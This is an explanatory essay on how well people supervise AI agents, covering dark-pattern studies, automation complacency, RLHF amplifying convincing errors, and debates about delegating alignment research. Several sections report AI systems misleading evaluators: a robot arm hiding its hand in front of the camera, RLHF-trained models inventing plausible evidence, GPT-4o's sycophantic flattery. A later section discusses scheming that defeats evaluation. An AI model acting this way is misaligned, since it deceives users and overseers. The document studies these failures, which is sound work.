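Some websites encourage mistakes through *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks themselves and to supervise OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, on the other eight. The supervisors watched recordings of Operator at work and could skip a task if they disagreed with its actions.

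Supervisors often got better results than people who did the tasks themselves. For example, 80 percent of supervisors avoided the harmful default setting, compared with 33 percent of people who used the website themselves. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, a tie at 100 percent in four and a worse result in two.

This comparison doesn't show how much the supervisors added, because Operator was already good at these tasks. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. The supervisors avoided the dark pattern at least 90 percent of the time on those 11 tasks, but between 25 and 82 percent of the time on the other five. They did worst when a website falsely implied that they had to create an account.

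Those five tasks were also hard for people working alone, so the confirmation requests may not have caused the failures. But asking a person to decide offers little protection if they don't see what is wrong.

Supervisors sometimes avoided a dark pattern without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported noticing no dark patterns in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of tasks they did themselves. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected and ignored the rest of the page.

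A supervisor who follows the agent's path may therefore miss the alternatives it passed over. If the task is to buy a bin bag, the supervisor can tell from the correct item in the basket that the agent completed the purchase, but not whether it also agreed to share the buyer's data.

### Automation complacency

In several of these studies, people checked agents less after a run of good results. This is consistent with *automation complacency*, in which people check a system less when it has usually been right. Psychologists studied this in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance.

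They also found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. People often want to divide their attention this way when they use agents. Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study said they would like to leave it running while they did something else.

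Reliability makes complacency more likely. According to the research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detect more failures when a system fails more often, although they still do worse than people doing the task by hand. Both experts and novices can become complacent. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error.

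It makes sense for supervisors to check somewhat less. If an agent is right 99 times out of 100, reviewing every result in detail could take longer than doing the work by hand. But if the one wrong result looks correct, the supervisor has no reason to choose it for review.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can fail after a run of good performance. It can give wrong advice, and a person who follows that advice makes an error of automation bias. It can also fail to give a warning, and a person who assumes that no warning means no problem makes an error of complacency. An AI agent's report can fail in both ways at once. For example, it may state that the work is complete and not mention that the agent guessed a price. A supervisor who questions the statements in the report would still miss the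 guess.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Two thirds of the programs in the silent-defect experiment had a fault when participants received them. If an agent makes mistakes less often, people may miss a larger share of them. The evidence for this comes mainly from visual search, in which people look for an object such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when 10 percent or fewer of the images contain one.

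There are two possible reasons. People may become worse at telling a target from harmless objects, or they may require more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these using two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets that a person reports, and F is the share of harmless images that the person wrongly reports. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person distinguishes targets from harmless images. The criterion, c, is higher when the person is more reluctant to report a target.

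Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of faulty work and wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound work. This gives a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of zero. If c rises to 0.8 while d′, the reviewer's ability to tell faulty work from sound work, stays the same, the reviewer catches only about 68 percent of the faulty work but wrongly rejects just 2 percent of the sound work.

With 1,000 pieces of work and 20 faults, the change increases missed faults from 2 to about 6 and reduces false alarms from 98 to about 18. Total errors fall from 100 to about 25, so the change is reasonable if both kinds of error do equal harm. It is a bad choice if a false alarm wastes five minutes and a missed fault wipes a customer's records.

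*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search where targets were rare (1 to 30 percent of images) with one where about half of the images contained a target. People were much more reluctant to report targets when they were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with targets from images without them, showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in reluctance, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

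Giving people feedback after every decision increased the shift. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that they were right to report nothing, which strengthens their expectation that the next image is also clear. A supervisor who approves 50 good results in a row may likewise come to expect that the next one is good.

Supervisors may also miss errors because their attention lapses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Someone whose mind has wandered may not be weighing the evidence at all, so asking them to apply a stricter standard wouldn't necessarily help.

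*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on several obvious remedies for the effect. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate it, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them where they hadn't looked. Having two people search produced mixed results.

Adding known targets worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of displays. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. The added displays seem to have helped by making targets appear more common. In a later experiment, though, the benefit depended on how closely the added targets resembled the ones people needed to find.

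Many countries require airports to insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, mainly to train and monitor staff. A company could similarly plant faults in an agent's work before a supervisor reviews it. But the planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and a company that knew what those looked like could probably write a test for them.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI agents. Someone looking for a T knows exactly what it looks like and needs only a few seconds, but a supervisor has to work out what the program should do before they can see that it ignored a refund. None of these experiments on AI agents compared common faults with rare ones.

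### Planted faults and real ones

The silent-defect experiment could have made participants more or less careful than they would be at work. They might have been more careful because they had just seen the agent fail in an obvious way and researchers were recording their eye movements. But they had no stake in the gym's software, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. The programs were single functions that took minutes to review, whereas a supervisor at work may receive changes across a large project that nobody can read in full.

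The planted faults were simple and resembled mistakes a human programmer might make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, argues that agents' errors may be harder to spot because agents work differently from people. It adds that reviewers may have to check a lot of AI-generated work quickly. These are predictions about difficult research tasks, and the experiments described here don't test them.

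A more important difference is that the researchers chose the faults in advance. The billing program ignored refunds because someone had inserted that mistake, which didn't help the agent achieve anything. An agent that optimises a proxy, such as passing the supplied tests, may neglect the same things in every program it writes.

A fault that follows a pattern could be easier to find, because a supervisor who notices the pattern once will know where to look next time. It could also be harder to find if the AI's proxy goal includes the supervisor's approval, since work with visible shortcuts would then score badly. Participants left most of the planted faults in place, even though nothing had been done to hide them.

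## Does training on human approval make errors harder to notice?

Training can produce faults that reviewers miss, even if nobody intends it. Companies train language models partly on human approval, and an error that a reviewer approves earns as much reward as a correct answer. If a reviewer approves an error through an ordinary lapse of attention, the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

### How approval becomes a reward

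Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random, and from time to time a person watched two short clips of its movements and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.

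A separate program, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73 percent. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the robot's behaviour to earn higher scores, and the person compared new clips as it improved. This took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that, across a wider set of tasks, people gave feedback on only about 0.1 percent of the agent's interactions, and the reward model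 scored the rest.

Developers train language models in much the same way, but with written answers instead of clips. They usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The reward is a proxy for a person's approval, which is itself a proxy for what the developer wants, such as a correct answer.

### What happens to the errors that remain

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, getting 600 right, 300 plainly wrong and 100 convincingly wrong. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the correct answers, 10 percent of the plainly wrong ones and 80 percent of the convincingly wrong ones. That makes 540, 30 and 80 approved answers, or 650 in total. If a round of training then makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its approval rate, the share of correct answers rises from 60 percent to 540/650, or about 83 percent.

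| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 831 |
| Plainly wrong | 300 | 46 |
| Convincingly wrong | 100 | 123 |
| Wrong, and reviewers reject it | 290 | 66 |
| Wrong, but reviewers approve it | 110 | 103 |
| False approval rate | 27.5% | 60.9% |

The reviewers are as careful as before, but they miss a larger share of the errors because training has removed most of the ones they could see. The model is better, and the chance that an approved answer is wrong has fallen from 17 percent to 12 percent. But the number of wrong answers they approve has barely changed. A manager who judged the model by the errors that reviewers caught would think it had improved more than fourfold.

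Whether more training helps or hurts depends on whether reviewers approve convincing errors more often than correct answers. With the approval rates above, they don't, and about 98 percent of answers are correct after 20 rounds, although reviewers would still miss 80 percent of the remaining errors. If reviewers approved 95 percent of convincing errors instead of 80 percent, the share of correct answers would peak at about 84 percent after two rounds and fall to 67 percent by the twentieth.

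Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. In an idealised form of RLHF, the probability of an answer y after training is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

where π₀(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Z is the average of exp(β · r) over the original answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The invented example is a special case in which exp(r) is the approval rate and β is the number of rounds.

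Let g be 1 for answers with some fault and 0 for all others. The share of answers with that fault then changes by

Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the original answers. A fault spreads if the answers that have it carry more weight than average. Average approval in the example is 65 percent, so convincing errors, at 80 percent, become more common and plain errors, at 10 percent, become rarer. The amount of change also depends on how mixed the original answers are. If the model almost never makes a particular error, there is little for training to amplify.

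Shapira and colleagues apply the theory to *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. They wrote prompts that each contained a user's mistake, produced 64 answers per prompt that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

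Approval rewarded correction on most of the prompts. However, the researchers had instructed a model to take each side, so its usual answers might score differently. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Because the bias remains even with unlimited comparisons, it doesn't come from having too few raters, and hiring more people who share a preference for agreement would only measure that preference more accurately.

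### The hand in front of the camera

Sometimes a reviewer cannot see the error. In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, human evaluators watched video of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. This received the same approval as a real grasp because the two looked alike on video, and it is presumably easier to position a hand than to pick something up.

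This is a problem of *partial observation*. The evaluators wanted the object in the robot's hand, but they could reward only what the camera showed them. A second camera would have helped, but watching the same clip more carefully might not have. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The lines solved this particular problem, but someone first had to realise that the hand was empty.

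A support desk manager who reads only an agent's closing messages has the same problem. The manager needs to see something the agent didn't write, such as whether the customer called again the next day.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

The robot hand is a single example, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether training on a stand-in for human approval makes people worse at judging a model's work. The study compared each of two small language models before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers.

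In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. Reviewers in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

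Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

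RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. It changed the reviewers' verdicts a great deal.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

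With the first reward model, reviewers did worse than chance. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong. The rates therefore rose because the wrong answers had become more persuasive, and not because the trained model had learned to answer the questions on which errors were easy to spot.

Laziness doesn't explain the result either. Reviewers used the full three minutes on the passages for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

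The evaluators' comments showed what had fooled them. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained version invented plausible evidence, including quotations full of economic statistics. It also defended one answer throughout, whereas the untrained version might start by defending answer A and end by defending B.

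The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that reviewers looked for first. In one case, both the trained and untrained versions wrote incorrect programs. The trained version's program passed 33 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained version's passed 58 percent. The reviewer found the fault in the untrained version's program by reading it. They couldn't follow the trained version's program, so they wrote three tests for it and approved it after it passed them all.

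Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for giving the right answer or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness went up, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the damage came mainly from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How good was the reward?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. In the question-answering task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded, not on whether it was true. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages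 and classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as not containing enough information to answer the question.

A model in that position can't learn to give correct answers, so it can only improve by arguing more persuasively. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, the same as guessing between two answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter in about 98 percent of answers, whatever the question.

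Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model and prompts but took the full passages away again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had in the original setup. The original result therefore depends on the model or the prompts as well as on the missing text. They didn't have the computing budget to find out whether the model or the prompts made the difference.

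Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often judge work without reading everything behind it. Many supervisors do work this way, and the robot's evaluators had the same problem. But the 2024 paper presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention that the reward model never saw the passage. A company that wanted correct answers would try to avoid withholding it. The question-answering figures are better read as showing what happens when neither the model nor its judge can determine the correct answer.

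The programming result has held up better, though nobody has rerun it with corrections. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. Still, most descriptions were complete, and passing two easy tests is some evidence that a program is correct. No person rated the programs during training, so the result isn't strictly about human feedback. The setup is closer to a supervisor who always runs a couple of simple tests, and the result suggests that an agent trained against such checks can learn to pass others like them.

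Another objection is that reviewers had only three minutes. Most people take about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so the reviewers had to rely heavily on the argument. People with no time limit produced the correct answers, so the errors were possible to detect. Time pressure alone can't explain why false approvals rose, because reviewers had the same limits for both versions of the model, but it may explain why they rose so much. The study didn't test how reviewers would have done with an hour or with AI assistance.

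The corrected experiment leaves the main question open, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. The selection effect predicts that a reward that usually favours correct answers will raise accuracy, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. It also predicts that people would miss a larger share of the 28 percent of answers that are still wrong than they missed before, but only human reviewers could test that. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

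### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

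OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check, though each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

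The person who gives a thumbs-up is usually the one who asked the question, and is therefore the most likely to share any mistake in it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on ratings from independent people. They haven't tested this, and OpenAI describes its own explanation as an early assessment.

Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model felt "slightly off". They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI could have held back the update on these impressions alone, but it went ahead because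 users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The favourable A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the model. The company had also trained the model partly to win thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would pass, as would one that had learned to be helpful. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the evaluations required before release measured it.

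That left the testers' unease as the only pre-release evidence of what had gone wrong. The company could easily overrule it because the testers had no measurement to support it and had not named a specific fault, and no rule required the company to act on it. The testers could not stop the launch themselves, so it went ahead despite their concerns.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It planned to add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. In its first account, it promised to revise how it collects feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts for more.

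OpenAI wrote these accounts within days of an embarrassing mistake, and hindsight makes the testers look wiser than they may have seemed at the time. OpenAI also didn't say in them how often testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be fine. If that happens with nearly every update, a rule that always stopped the launch would be unworkable. A more practical rule would let a tester briefly delay the launch and require someone to investigate the complaint. In this case, OpenAI might have been able to measure what felt "slightly off" by spending a day giving the model prompts that contained a user's mistake and counting how often it agreed.

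## Can you safely delegate work you do not understand?

Most of the people who missed faults in these experiments could have done the work themselves. The programmers could have written the billing function, and the readers could have found the right answer in the passage given more time. But people also want to delegate work that is beyond them, and researchers disagree about whether people can supervise such work. Much of the dispute concerns *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because leading AI developers have proposed using AI systems to do this research.

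### The ignorant client

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (John Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some drawn in green ink and some in transparent ink. An expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is what usually happens when people delegate mental work that they couldn't do themselves. His argument has four premises:

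1. A client who doesn't understand a field doesn't know what they need, what to ask or what is possible, so they can't direct an expert well.
2. It takes some expertise to recognise an expert, so the client can't reliably choose a good one.
3. The client often can't tell when the work is bad, so they can't correct it by trial and error.
4. Making the expert more capable or less deceptive does little about any of this.

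He concludes that the client's ignorance, more than the expert's ability, limits what people can delegate.

To support the second premise, Wentworth quotes the essayist Paul Graham's claim that managers without taste can't recognise a good designer from a portfolio. Someone delegating to an AI system similarly has to choose which behaviour to prompt or reward. If they can't tell good alignment research from a plausible imitation, they will reward both, just as RLHF reviewers reward convincing errors.

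Wentworth also gives an example of a failure that nobody notices. Someone asks a model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds no sign of deception, so their manager trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text would usually follow such a question, so its answer was no evidence about the plan. The example fits the models of the time, and Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler, but ruling out deception still doesn't make an answer right.

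The first three premises describe a real risk, and more skilled programmers did catch more silent defects. The fourth is weaker. An expert who asks good questions can make up for some of a client's ignorance, as a small model did when fault reports left out details. A chief executive can also run an engineering firm without being able to do all the engineering. Wentworth can reply that an ignorant client cannot tell whether they have found such an expert, but he offers no measurements showing that ignorance is the main limit rather than one of several.

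### Is checking easier than doing?

Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who worked together on the backflip experiment, are more hopeful. In 2022, Leike proposed building an AI system that is just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research. The proposal relies on a claim both have made, that evaluating work is easier than producing it, but whether this is true depends on the kind of work.

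Some work is easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the answer by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. The check works whoever solved the puzzle and whatever their motives. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and most believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve. However, as noted in the discussion of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), this means only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

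A claim that a program has no security flaws is much harder to check. One flaw disproves it, but each passed test shows only that the program handles one input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 585 years. If 30,000 random inputs all work, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

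Proving a formal assertion would cover every input, but writing the assertion can be hard. The same discussion gives the example of a person who receives a large piece of code from a contractor. Specifying what they want in a form that a verification tool accepts may take as much work as writing the code. Checking can even be harder than doing, because a programmer can stick to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the programmer used.

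Whether an owner can safely delegate a building's design depends on who checks it. The owner can tell from a drawing whether the kitchen is big enough, but not whether the beams will hold. A structural engineer can calculate that with less effort than the design took, partly because engineers have learned from earlier buildings that failed. Waiting to see whether the beams hold isn't a good test, since a weak beam may last for years until a heavy snowfall. The owner can therefore delegate the design safely only with help from someone who has much of the designer's knowledge.

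It may be impossible to check a conceptual argument by calculation. Suppose an AI system argues that its more powerful successors will keep the goals people gave them. If nobody can test this on existing systems, a reader can only check the argument by thinking it through. A reader who finds a gap knows the argument is flawed, but one who finds none can't tell whether the argument is sound or they missed a gap.

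One critic of the 2024 post, who shares Christiano's view, objected that it attacks the wrong claim, because someone can believe that checking is *easier* than doing without believing that it is *easy*. Another reader pointed out that finding out whether a chair is comfortable takes less effort than making one, so buying a chair makes sense even if it has faults the buyer won't notice.

Wentworth answered that people can rely on outsourced work for the properties they can check, but these rarely include everything that matters. A chair that feels comfortable in the shop may still give its owner a sore neck by holding them at an awkward angle to their screen. With dangerous AI, he argues, delegation fails if even one property is both necessary for survival and hard to check.

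Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Delegation saves work if checking the result takes less effort than doing the task, but whether it is safe depends on how much harm the faults that checking misses could cause.

### Can the client learn?

One commenter on Wentworth's 2023 post pointed out that the client in the sketch already has a good way to check the work: she can look at a drawing, ask for changes and look again. Many people commission work this way, and it suits goals that become clear only once there is a draft. But Wentworth's third premise still applies, because new drafts help only if the client can see what is wrong with the old ones. The commenter accepted that alignment research has no equivalent of looking at a drawing, but thought people could still delegate the parts they know how to check, such as suggesting ideas for experts to criticise.

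The same reader argued that if people can't judge an AI system's alignment research, they can't do that research themselves either. Wentworth agreed that this may be true at any given time, but replied that people will be able to judge more as they learn. The reader then suggested that people could begin by checking proposed methods of verification. Wentworth compared this to the client hiring someone to plan how to verify the seven lines, when she should pick up a pencil and try to draw them.

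Wentworth's main advice is therefore to learn the field, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. A manager who knows that a model can be wrong without being deceptive is more likely to question its answer. He also sees some value in better interfaces. In a story he retells, pilots kept confusing the levers for the flaps and the landing gear until someone put a small rubber wheel on one of them. But an interface designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, so someone still needs the expertise.

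A later review of the post raises the different objection that people can understand ideas they couldn't have invented. Otherwise, someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else. An AI system trained to explain itself well might therefore teach its client enough to judge its work. But the reviewer warns that developers can test the explanations only on questions they can judge, and the system may behave differently on the rest. The reviewer also warns that a reckless company might ask its AI system for a plan and get a reckless one.

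### Judging the work or trusting its source

A client who can't judge the work may still have reason to trust whoever produced it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines how it was produced. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can try to follow its claims or look at the authors' reputations and the peer review.

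Most people judge work partly by checking it and partly by what they know about whoever produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't have invented such a good story. A superintelligent Bob could have, so his alibi would be weaker evidence. An employer's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee has deliberately hidden, so the review is good enough only if the employer has grounds to think the employee isn't hiding any.

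Output-focused evaluation fails when the work is too difficult for the evaluator. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory, even if they divided the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

Process-focused evaluation is harder with AI systems than with people, because a researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work but may not have it for an AI system. Carlsmith suggests studying how a system's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. For example, developers could train it on level 1 physics problems, test it on level 2, and use the result to predict its performance on level 3, which they can't check. He warns that this fails if the system is *scheming*, meaning deliberately misleading people as part of an effort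 to gain power. It can also fail without scheming, because a system that has only learned to satisfy evaluators may do just as well on level 2 as one that has learned to solve the problems correctly, which is the problem Friedl and colleagues identified.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends supervising how a system reaches an answer in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, because systems can game measures of the outcome. This gives the supervisor more to examine, but they have to understand the steps. People who supervised a web agent often accepted wrong answers because its steps seemed reasonable.

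Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with a clear metric, an experiment or a mathematical proof. He worries more about conceptual research, where progress has been less clear and people still disagree widely. He proposes using AI systems for experimental work first, partly to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. In one possible experiment, physicists who don't know string theory would try to use an AI system to reproduce recent results that its developers had kept out of its training. This would also test Wentworth's argument, since the physicists would be ignorant clients and the experimenters would know the answers.

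AI systems can already do some alignment research where progress is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, using public benchmarks to measure progress. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

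The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that these results may not extend to open-ended research and describes the benchmarks as proxies for how models behave in use. It checked only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so the methods may have harmed other abilities. The agents succeeded at work that people already had ways to measure, so the results don't contradict Wentworth's argument about work the client can't judge.

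*Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that much of the remaining research will consist of tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It warns that the resulting errors could make a dangerous system look safe even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper, argues that structural barriers limit alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises the idea that the research will speed up as AI systems become more capable, which has led some forecasters to expect most of the work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper's argument complicates Wentworth's remedy, since people who understand the work also need the time and authority to act on what they find. OpenAI's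 testers, for example, sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update but couldn't stop its release.

### What the delegation theorem requires

People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from theirs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of financial advisers who charge fees and doctors who spend less time on a case than the patient would like. It uses a mathematical model to work out when such delegation is rational.

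The model has a principal, who decides whether to delegate, and an agent. The principal has probabilities π and a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the principal values it. In each possible state of the world ω, the agent has its own probabilities and its own utility function V_ω. The principal doesn't know which state is real, and so is also uncertain about what the agent believes and wants. Given a set of options A, the agent picks B(A), the option it expects to like best. The principal should be willing to delegate every decision if, for every set A and every option a in it,

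E_π[u(B(A))] ≥ E_π[u(a)].

Here E_π is the average that the principal expects, and E_ω is the average that the agent expects in state ω. Let [ω] be all the states in which the agent has the same beliefs and values as in ω. The theorem says that the principal should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for all options a and b and every state ω,

if E_π[u(a) | [ω]] > E_π[u(b) | [ω]], then E_ω[V_ω(a)] > E_ω[V_ω(b)].

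The agent must prefer one option to another whenever the principal would, if the principal knew exactly what the agent believes and wants. The principal must also broadly accept the agent's view of which events are more likely. Herrmann and colleagues describe these conditions as near-perfect alignment.

A simple case shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose that in some states the agent prefers option b to option a, but the principal would prefer a after learning the agent's beliefs and values. Let c be an option that gives the same result as a in those states and as b in all others. If the agent has to choose between b and c in one of those states, it takes b, because c gives the same result as a there. In all other states, b and c give the same result. The principal would therefore do better to choose c than to delegate.

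The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that both parties maximise expected utility, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. It also requires a rich enough set of options, for instance one that includes combinations like c. Real AI systems don't meet these assumptions exactly. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the result is still informative, because opaque and inconsistent systems should be even harder to trust with every decision.

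Limited delegation requires much less than full delegation. The support desk's managers shouldn't give every decision to an agent whose goal is to close tickets, but they can let it handle password resets if closing those tickets always means solving the problem.

An agent can also be useful even if its beliefs are wrong. Herrmann and colleagues imagine someone who will be offered a bet on rain and thinks rain is 50 percent likely. The agent always says 60 percent when it is going to rain and 40 percent when it isn't. The agent is badly underconfident, but the person never does worse by letting it decide, whatever the bet costs. If a bet that pays $1 costs 90 cents, the agent will wrongly refuse it on a rainy day, but so would the person without the agent's forecast.

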